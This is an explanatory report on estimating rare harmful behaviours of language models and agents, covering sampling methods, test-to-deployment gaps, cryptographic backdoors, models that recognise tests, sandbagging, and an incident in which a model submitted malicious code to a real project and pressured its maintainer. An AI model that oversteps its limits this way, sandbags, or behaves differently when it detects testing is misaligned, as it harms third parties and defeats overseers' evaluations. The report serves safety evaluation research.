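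In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the worst query a model will receive in deployment. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no bad replies, but it still gives 1,000 elicitation probabilities, and the highest of these indicate how quickly the risk rises as the number of queries grows.

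The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the scores have the shape called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

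log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares. To make a forecast for a deployment of n queries, they find the score at which S(ψ) equals 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

The rule is easier to see with each probability written as 10^−k. The straight line then means that k shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the coding agent's sessions has a leak probability of at least 10^−8, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. Here k shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Extending the line gives 10^−4.5 for the worst of 10,000 sessions and 10^−1.9, or 1.3%, for the worst of 10 million, three tenfold steps later. The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the test. If the 1-in-1,000 session had a leak probability of 10^−6.4 instead of 10^−6, the forecast for 10 million sessions would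 be 0.24%.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. The event was usually the model producing one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because a single pass through the model gives that sentence's exact probability. This shortcut misses the same instructions worded differently, and it would also understate the risk of a coding agent leaking a key, which can happen in many ways.

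The forecasts missed the true worst-query probability by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by an average of 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the average error to be 1.7 orders, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

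The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve, so they are estimates and not upper bounds. The team also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. This measure is closer to the coding company's tolerance of one leak a year. In a smaller experiment, they dropped the fixed sentence, drew at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its replies. This version needs only black-box access, but 100 replies cannot measure an elicitation probability far below 1 in 100.

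Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a fit to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

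They trace the errors to two assumptions. One is that the line stays straight out to deployment scale, but it curves for several common distributions, including the bell curve. The other is that the test contains the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. If users send ten billion prompts, about 100 of them will be of this kind, but a tester who tries only a million will most likely see none. Fitting a better curve would not help, because it would still describe only the kinds of query that were in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings.

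### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a modified distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the modification. If p(y) is the probability of an output y under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the modified one, called the *proposal*, then

P(event) = average, over outputs drawn from q, of [p(y)/q(y)] × (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not)

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the output's *weight*. The evaluator needs the token probabilities of both models to calculate it, and usually needs the original model's trained parameters to build a good proposal.

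Suppose that, on one task, the coding agent leaks a key only by pasting it into a public bug report, and does so in 2 runs out of 100 million. The team steers a copy of the model so that it does this in 20% of runs. Each leak by the copy has a weight of 0.00000002/0.2, or 1 in 10 million. In 1,000 runs the copy leaks about 200 times, so the estimate is 200 × 10^−7/1,000 = 2 in 100 million, which matches the true rate. Chance variation in the number of leaks changes the estimate by about 12% either way. With plain sampling, the team would need about 50 million runs to see one leak.

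Now suppose the agent can also leak a key by encoding it in a web address, and the team has not thought of this.

| Route | Original model | Steered copy | Weight of each leak | Expected leaks in 1,000 runs of the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug report | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 5 | 0.0000001 | 200 |
| Web address | 18 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.18 | 0.001 |

The true rate is 2 in 10 million, twice the company's limit. But 99.9% of the time, 1,000 runs of the copy contain no web-address leak, and the team again reports about 2 in 100 million, a fifth of the limit. In the other 0.1% of cases, a single leak with a weight of 0.18 makes the estimate about 900 times too high. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions. But a team that does it once will almost certainly get a number ten times too low, and could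 not detect the problem from its 200 observed leaks.

Long outputs make this harder. An output's weight is the product of the probability ratios at each token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. A few outputs can then dominate the estimate.

Importance sampling would give an upper bound if someone could rule out missed routes. Suppose the company proved that the steered copy makes *every* possible leak at least 1,000 times as likely. Then 30,000 runs of the copy without a leak would put the copy's leak rate below 1 in 10,000, and the original's below 1 in 10 million. None of the methods here comes with such a proof, so their results are estimates.

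### Tests of importance sampling on language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) stated the problem in the form that much later work cites. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. They wanted methods that could eventually help with inputs that are rare in training but that an attacker or a change in use could make common.

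Their experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and the event was a particular target token being the model's most likely next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They selected targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model.

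Researchers compared two approaches to estimating the probability that a model outputs a rare target token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target. One version adjusts each position in the input separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together. *Activation extrapolation* doesn't need to find any such input. Its better version records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

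| Method | Typical error on the four-layer model |
| --- | --- |
| Always guessing the same number | Factor of 14 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve | Factor of 12 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | Factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Factor of 5 |

These factors are root-mean-square errors converted from the squared logarithmic errors that Wu and Hilton report. They understate every method's error, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other target tokens. An evaluator worried about one catastrophic event has no known probabilities to fit such a curve to.

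Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, but the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They hope that better estimates can be deduced from a model's internal workings, an approach covered in a later section. In their tests, though, the recombination method stopped improving when they gave it many more samples, which shows that its independence assumption was wrong.

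Later work has mostly kept the prompt fixed and estimated how often random sampling produces a bad reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds its proposal distribution by adding a "harmful" direction to the model's activations. With 500 samples it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the estimate. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 1 in 200 billion to 1 in 670 after a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning. For Qwen2.5-7B the estimate went from zero to 14%. Some of this is probably a real effect of wording, but an estimate of zero could also mean that the method missed a way for the model to produce a bad reply, and 1 in 200 billion is too rare to check by plain sampling.

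Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call the missed-route problem *under-coverage*. They point out that some earlier methods need examples of the event to build the proposal, and that these can be as hard to get as the estimate. Their method makes the event more likely by changing the model's weights through gradient descent, guided by a smooth stand-in for the event. It also penalises the proposal for moving too far from the original model, and increases the penalty when a few samples begin to dominate. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

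This is the most encouraging result for the coding company, since its limit is in that range. But the models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, both tiny by current standards. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error was 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16. Other methods sometimes miss the event entirely. In one test in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), direct sampling gave an event a probability of 9 in 100,000, but a competing method that learns to guide sampling towards the event returned an estimate of zero in 7.5% of its runs.

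### Reaching a rare event in stages

A different approach breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard version called adaptive multilevel splitting. The evaluator scores a population of samples by how close they come to the event, discards those below a threshold, copies the rest and randomly varies the copies while keeping them above the threshold. The evaluator repeats this with rising thresholds until samples reach the event. The event's estimated probability is the product of the fractions of samples that survived each stage.

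*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that the evaluator can reach only through prompts and replies. To vary a prompt at random without distorting the probabilities, the evaluator needs an exact distribution over prompts. Real users don't supply one, so the paper's framework, RARETRAP, constructs it artificially. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, maps them into the token space of a small surrogate language model, and takes the nearest token at each of 40 positions. Small changes to the 200 numbers give related prompts, which the evaluator sends to the model under test.

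The team measured two kinds of wasteful behaviour: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, a tenth of the initial prompts produced replies of at least 878 tokens. Among prompts above that threshold, a tenth reached 1,719 tokens, and among prompts above 1,719, a tenth reached 8,118. Of the prompts above 8,118, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 replies, and plain sampling would be expected to find only one reply of that length in the same number.

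The table gives the results for all twelve models with the same surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model | Replies of 20,000 tokens or more | Near-endless repetition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 2.3% |
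| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | not tested |

Eshra and colleagues describe these rates as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as the rates users would see in deployment. The rates depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Nemotron-Nano's share of very long replies was 55% with a surrogate built from its own tokens, instead of 0.9%. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates are most useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

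The team checked four of the estimates against direct sampling. Each, averaged over five runs, fell within the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from the direct samples. The lowest probability in the study, about 1 in 4,300, is more than 2,000 times the coding company's limit, and the team makes no claim about accuracy at much rarer levels.

Splitting also needs a score that rises as the event gets closer. Reply length is ideal, because a reply has to pass 8,000 tokens to reach 20,000. A leak is a yes-or-no event, so the company would have to define stages, such as opening a file that contains a key, copying the key into a command and then contacting an outside address. If some leaks skip those stages, as when the agent uploads a whole folder without opening the file, the procedure tends to discard the sessions that lead to them.

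### Adding up the harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues use a tree search instead of sampling. The tree contains all possible replies to one prompt, starting from the empty reply, and each branch adds one token. Their program repeatedly picks the most promising partial reply, extends it with likely next tokens and passes each extension to the detector. When the detector flags an extension, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it.

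The total is a sound lower bound because the branches do not overlap, so the program counts no reply twice. The event is also defined so that a harmful reply stays harmful whatever is added later, so the whole probability of a flagged branch belongs in the total. The program chooses which branch to explore by combining each branch's probability with a measure of how closely the model's activations match those of known harmful replies. If the measure leads to a bad choice, the program finds fewer harmful branches, but the bound is still sound. Computing the measure requires white-box access to the model.

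In one experiment the team asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1.0, the program showed that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 1 in 2.4 million. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful replies and showed only that the probability was below 1 in 19, so the true value could be anywhere between those two bounds.

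The gap shows why this method cannot certify safety. To get a sound upper bound, the program would have to confirm that nearly all the probability lies on harmless replies. With 1,000 tokens and replies of up to 128 tokens, it can finish only a handful of replies, and any it has not explored might be harmful. A low total may mean that the model is safe or that the search missed harmful replies. Nazeri and colleagues say that finding harmful replies shows a model cannot be certified as safe, but this is true only if the requirement is a probability of zero. The lower bound for Phi-4 was about 2 in 100 trillion, which is compatible with almost any tolerance.

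The bound also depends on the detector. In a test about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the detector flagged any reply that named one of three software tools, including replies warning that hacking is illegal.

The comparison of temperatures shows how little plain sampling can reveal about rare events. At 0.7, no harmful reply appeared and the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0, the four harmful replies made the limits jump, so the result depended on when the evaluator stopped. In the explosives experiment, the evaluator had too few samples to tell the two temperatures apart. From 1.0 to 0.2, the upper limit from sampling fell only from 5.2% to 3.8%, while the lower bound from the tree fell by a factor of about a trillion.

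A key leak suits this method in one way, since the agent can't take back a key it has sent. But an agent's session also depends on what its tools return, and nobody knows how likely each possible web page is. The company would have to run the search in a sandbox with fixed files and tool responses, and the bound would apply only to that situation.

### Choosing a method and testing the forecast

| Method | Access needed | Result | Most likely failure |
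| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tail extrapolation | Token probabilities, or many replies per query | Estimate | The test lacks a risky kind of query |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities, usually weights | Estimate | The proposal misses a route to the event |
| Splitting, as in RARETRAP | Prompts and replies only | Estimate for an artificial set of prompts | The event occurs without near misses |
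| Tree search | Weights and activations | Lower bound for one prompt | The search finds too few harmful branches |

The company should probably begin with the tree search, because a lower bound above the limit is enough to show that the agent fails. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sessions starts from a particular template, and the search proves that the agent leaks in at least 1 in 1,000 of those. The overall rate is then at least 1 in a million, ten times the limit, and the company can stop and fix the agent. If the search finds nothing serious, the company still needs an estimate for all its traffic. It could use importance sampling to measure the leak probability of each logged session, then extrapolate from the highest ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines importance sampling and extrapolation in this way, which removes the need for Jones and colleagues' fixed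 sentence.

Suppose the company has estimated leak probabilities for 100,000 logged sessions. It could test its forecast as follows.

1. Pick 1,000 sessions at random, fit the line to the ten highest scores and forecast the worst of the other 99,000.
2. Compare the forecast with the actual worst session. Schwarzer and Niekum also compare the lower ranks, since the tenth-highest of 99,000 scores is a check on the forecast for 9,900.
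3. Repeat with many random splits, and record how often the forecast is too low and by how much.
4. Fit the line to all 100,000 sessions and forecast the worst of 10 million. This is the same hundredfold stretch that the company has just tested.

Random splits put the same kinds of session on both sides, so they test whether the line is straight but not whether the sample is representative. *Estimating Tail Risks* split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so paraphrases of the same request could appear on both sides. The larger part was also only 2.3 times the size of the smaller. A harder test would fit the line to July's sessions and forecast September's, or leave out one department at a time. Neither test can reveal a kind of session too rare to appear in the 100,000.

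Importance sampling and splitting need a different check, using events common enough to count directly. The team could plant harmless dummy keys, choose tasks on which the agent leaks them about once in 10,000 sessions, and see how often the method's estimates fall below the counted rate. It could also calculate the weight under the proposal of every real leak that testers have found by other means. A weight far above the rest indicates a route that the proposal samples too rarely, like the web address in the example.

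These checks show how far an estimate can be trusted. If a method puts the agent's leak rate at 1 in 50 million, the rate appears to be a fifth of the agent's limit. But if the method was typically off by a factor of 50 on measurable cases, the true rate could easily be 1 in a million, which is ten times the limit.

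## When test results do not carry over to deployment

A bound from sampling holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Thirty thousand sessions without a leak, sampled from the July to September logs, bound the coding agent's leak rate at 1 in 10,000 for sessions like those. Suppose that in October the company starts moving its keys into a new type of configuration file, which the agent always pastes into public bug reports. Only one in a million of the logged sessions involved such a file, but now one in ten does. The bound is still correct for the old mix of sessions, but the agent now leaks about a million keys a year.

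### A trigger that is rare in testing

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be in this situation. A *trigger* is an input feature that is rare in testing and switches the system to different behaviour. It appears in at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs. Without the trigger, the system's outputs are identical to those of a safe system. L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with and without the trigger. For the coding agent, ε is one in a million and δ is 0.1. L is 1 because the agent always leaks with the new file type and never without it.

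A trigger can exist without anyone planting it. Srivastava gives the examples of a chatbot whose tests contain little abusive language and a self-driving car whose tests contain little snow. δ can also vary between users. In the car example, it is close to 1 for someone who lives in a snowy region, even if it is small for the average driver.

Suppose the tester draws m random inputs. With probability (1 − ε)^m none of them contains the trigger, and then a safe system and an unsafe one produce the same results. Their risks in deployment differ by at least δL, so no single estimate can be close to both. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two systems, the tester's average error is at least

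(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With m = 30,000, the tests miss the trigger 97% of the time, and the average error is at least 0.1 × 1/4 × 0.97, or 2.4 percentage points. That is about 240,000 times the company's limit of 1 in 10 million, and a cleverer analysis of the same results would not remove it. The formula also understates the minimum error. When the results are identical, the errors for the two systems add up to at least δL, so one of them must be at least half of that, which doubles the minimum to 4.9 points.

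A tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε random tests to encounter the trigger at least once with probability 1 − η, where ε is the probability that a random test contains the trigger. This is the zero-failure bound solved for the number of tests. For a one-in-a-million trigger, the tester needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance and 4.6 million for a 99% chance.

| Share of test sessions with the trigger | Chance that 30,000 tests miss it | Chance that 30 million tests miss it |
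| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | Negligible |
| 1 in 1 million | 97% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.97% | 74% |

The number of leaks in October is the same in all three rows because it depends on δ. Thirty million clean sessions would establish the company's limit for the old traffic, but they could easily miss the trigger in the last row. A tester who does find a trigger still doesn't know how common it will be in use.

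Choosing each test in the light of earlier results does not help in the worst case. Srivastava's proof scatters the trigger over the input space with a random hash function, a formula that assigns each input an unpredictable number between 0 and 1. Inputs with numbers below ε contain the trigger. Whichever input the tester tries next, it has a probability of ε of containing the trigger, so m tests find one with a probability of at most mε. The average error in the worst case is then at least

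(εL/4)(1 − mε)

For the company, this is 2.4 in 10 million, still more than twice its limit. The formula uses ε instead of δ because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. The formula is no reason to avoid deliberately testing triggers that people might guess. An engineer who thought of trying new file types would find the October leak in one session.

To carry a bound over to deployment, the company must assume a limit on how much the test and deployment distributions differ. If no kind of session is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, the deployment leak rate is at most k times the test rate. With k = 10, a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. For the new file type, k is 100,000. Srivastava instead uses the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any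 set of inputs. Harm can then differ by at most τL. This helps little with rare events, because keeping the difference below 1 in 10 million would require almost identical mixes of sessions.

These theorems describe a worst case. Srivastava builds unsafe systems to defeat the tester, and notes that ordinary trained models may not contain such triggers. The main proofs also assume that an unsafe system shows no sign of its unsafe behaviour when the trigger is absent. Real models often show signs, such as the raised leak probabilities that extrapolation methods use.

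Srivastava also offers a white-box method for estimating deployment risk. It assumes a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activations, with known error rates for recognising the trigger. If γ is the probe's catch rate plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly clears, minus 1, then (18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η) samples are enough to estimate the risk to within r with probability at least 1 − η. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, this formula gives about 1.5 million samples for an estimate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. But the theorem requires samples from deployment as well as from testing, and the method's main advantage over black-box testing is this access to deployment data. Anyone who has deployment inputs can run the system on them and measure the harm directly, which takes about 18,000 samples for the same accuracy by a standard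 formula.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Someone who trains a model can also plant a trigger, which security researchers call a *backdoor*. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can detect certain backdoors. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

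Their black-box construction works on any model and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The malicious trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If the signature is valid, the trainer controls the output, and otherwise the model behaves as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model behaves differently, so the guarantee depends on forgery being infeasible. It covers only black-box testers, because someone reading the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

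Srivastava's related result uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. The trigger appears in every deployment input but almost never in the tests. This proof needs a stronger restriction on the tester, who must be unable to compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could produce triggers. Signatures avoid this problem because being able to check a signature does not let the tester produce one.

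The white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues is harder to defend against but covers fewer models, only those that apply fixed random transformations to the input and train just what comes after them. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a tester with the full weights and training data cannot tell the result from an honestly trained model. For random Fourier features, one kind of random transformation, the proof assumes that it is hard to detect a hidden direction along which noisy data follow a repeating pattern, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. For simple random networks, the proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. In that problem, the hidden direction involves only a few coordinates and the data vary slightly more along it.

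The white-box proof does not cover large language models, since ordinary training changes all their layers. The black-box proof does cover them, and it matters most to a company that buys a model from a supplier it does not trust. Such a company cannot determine whether the model has a backdoor by testing it more. It could look for ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues study this approach in a 2025 paper, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites.

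### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell tests from real use, real use can act as the trigger. Then ε is the share of tests that the model misclassifies as real use, and δ is the share of real sessions that it correctly classifies as real.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was practical or to assess the model. They chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that worked well for one model could leave another scoring near chance. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition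 gives 1. The models scored between 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

A model does not have to recognise tests very accurately to defeat them. At an AUROC of 0.89, if its ratings of tests and of real use follow two bell curves of equal width, it misjudges about one in five of each. An agent that leaked keys whenever it took a session to be real would then leak in thousands of the company's 30,000 tests. If the agent instead leaked only when its rating was above a cutoff that one test in a million exceeds, then on the same curves it would leak in about one real session in 800. It would have a 97% chance of leaking in none of the 30,000 tests, and it would leak more than 12,000 keys a year in real use. Nobody has measured the ratings that far into the tails, so these last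 figures are only an illustration.

A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, yet not notice it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations alone.

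Recognising a test also matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations to make it behave as it did with real users. This shows that a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour in response, but not that this happens without deliberate training. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

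### The October 2026 replays

The most detailed recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to its model Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured the maintainer to accept it, while describing the people involved as part of the exercise.

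Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated tools. They stopped the task just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its own work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would do harm.

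A test made of questions therefore samples a different distribution from a test made of tasks. If the coding company asked its agent 30,000 times whether it should send a key outside, and the agent answered correctly every time, the company could bound how often the agent answers wrongly, but not how often it leaks keys.

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the exercise. They also counted how often the models' reasoning included the correct statement that their tool results were fabricated.

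| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they stay within the limits they have been given. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts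 to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The zero failure counts are also weak evidence, because 0 failures in 100 scenarios, counting scenarios instead of runs, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% on new scenarios of the same kind.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked because it thought the environment was fake, in which case 32% overstates how often it would attack on the real internet. Evaluators can't simply discount such results, because models are sometimes wrong about what is real. In traces quoted by iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 judged that the code-hosting site GitHub was "genuinely real", but then treated the developers there as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation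 without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of good behaviour in deployment if the model recognises the test. This is a problem for anyone who needs an upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour, because the evidence for that bound comes from test runs in which the model behaved well.

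### Ability that tests do not show

Some safety claims rest on what a system cannot do. The coding company might argue that its agent couldn't smuggle a key past a filter because it isn't skilled enough at disguising data. This argument fails if the tests understated the agent's skill.

The most common reason that test results do not carry over to deployment is probably that testers put in too little effort. AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations limit how much computation an agent may use, and that raising the limits changes both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. An agent that fails a task with an hour of computation in testing may succeed with a day of computation in deployment. A model may also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, in tests.

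In December 2025, AISI published a study that used an auditing game to test whether sandbagging can be detected. One team fine-tuned five models and trained some of them to sandbag, meaning to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried ten methods of identifying the sandbagging models, but could not do so reliably. A sandbagging model can imitate a weaker model well enough to defeat tests based only on its outputs. Fine-tuning the models on the test task was better at recovering the ability, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of the other models too, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

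Why the first test missed the ability hardly matters to the company, which needs to know what the agent can do. It should fine-tune a copy on examples of disguising dummy keys, measure how often the copy succeeds, and use that figure in its safety argument. This method needs correct demonstrations, which may not exist for tasks beyond the evaluators' own skill. Like any capability test, it gives only a lower bound on what the agent can do. It also gives no information about the leak rate, since an agent trained to disguise keys differs from the one in use.

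Fine-tuning can also undo protections. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download, was effective but might not withstand later fine-tuning. A developer who releases weights therefore has to test what the model could do after users modify it.

### Tests built from real usage

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method that Williams, Raymond and Carroll published at OpenAI in 2025. The evaluator takes a real conversation, removes the last model reply and has the new model write a replacement. Because everything before that reply is genuine, the conversation contains few signs of a test.

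Some clues that a conversation is a test remain. Li and colleagues applied the method to conversations from six models, removing up to nine of the last messages and having each model rewrite them. However many they replaced, the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Conversations from Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use to every model that judged them. Li and colleagues suggest using conversations from the same model family as the model under test. The coding company can do this easily if it has logs from an earlier version of its agent.

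An agent's session is harder to rebuild than a conversation because the company has to replace the live keys with convincing dummies and simulate the replies of websites and other tools. GPT-6 Astra's results show how easy a simulation can be to detect. In 2026, AISI placed an agent in a sandbox on its research platform, and despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

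Realistic tests address the risk that the agent recognises it is being tested, but they can still miss situations that arise in deployment. If the first part of each session comes from the old agent, the test never reaches situations that only the new agent's earlier decisions would create. A test built from the July to September logs also has the same mix of sessions as those logs, so it doesn't reflect later changes in what users do. It would contain the new file type only once in a million sessions.

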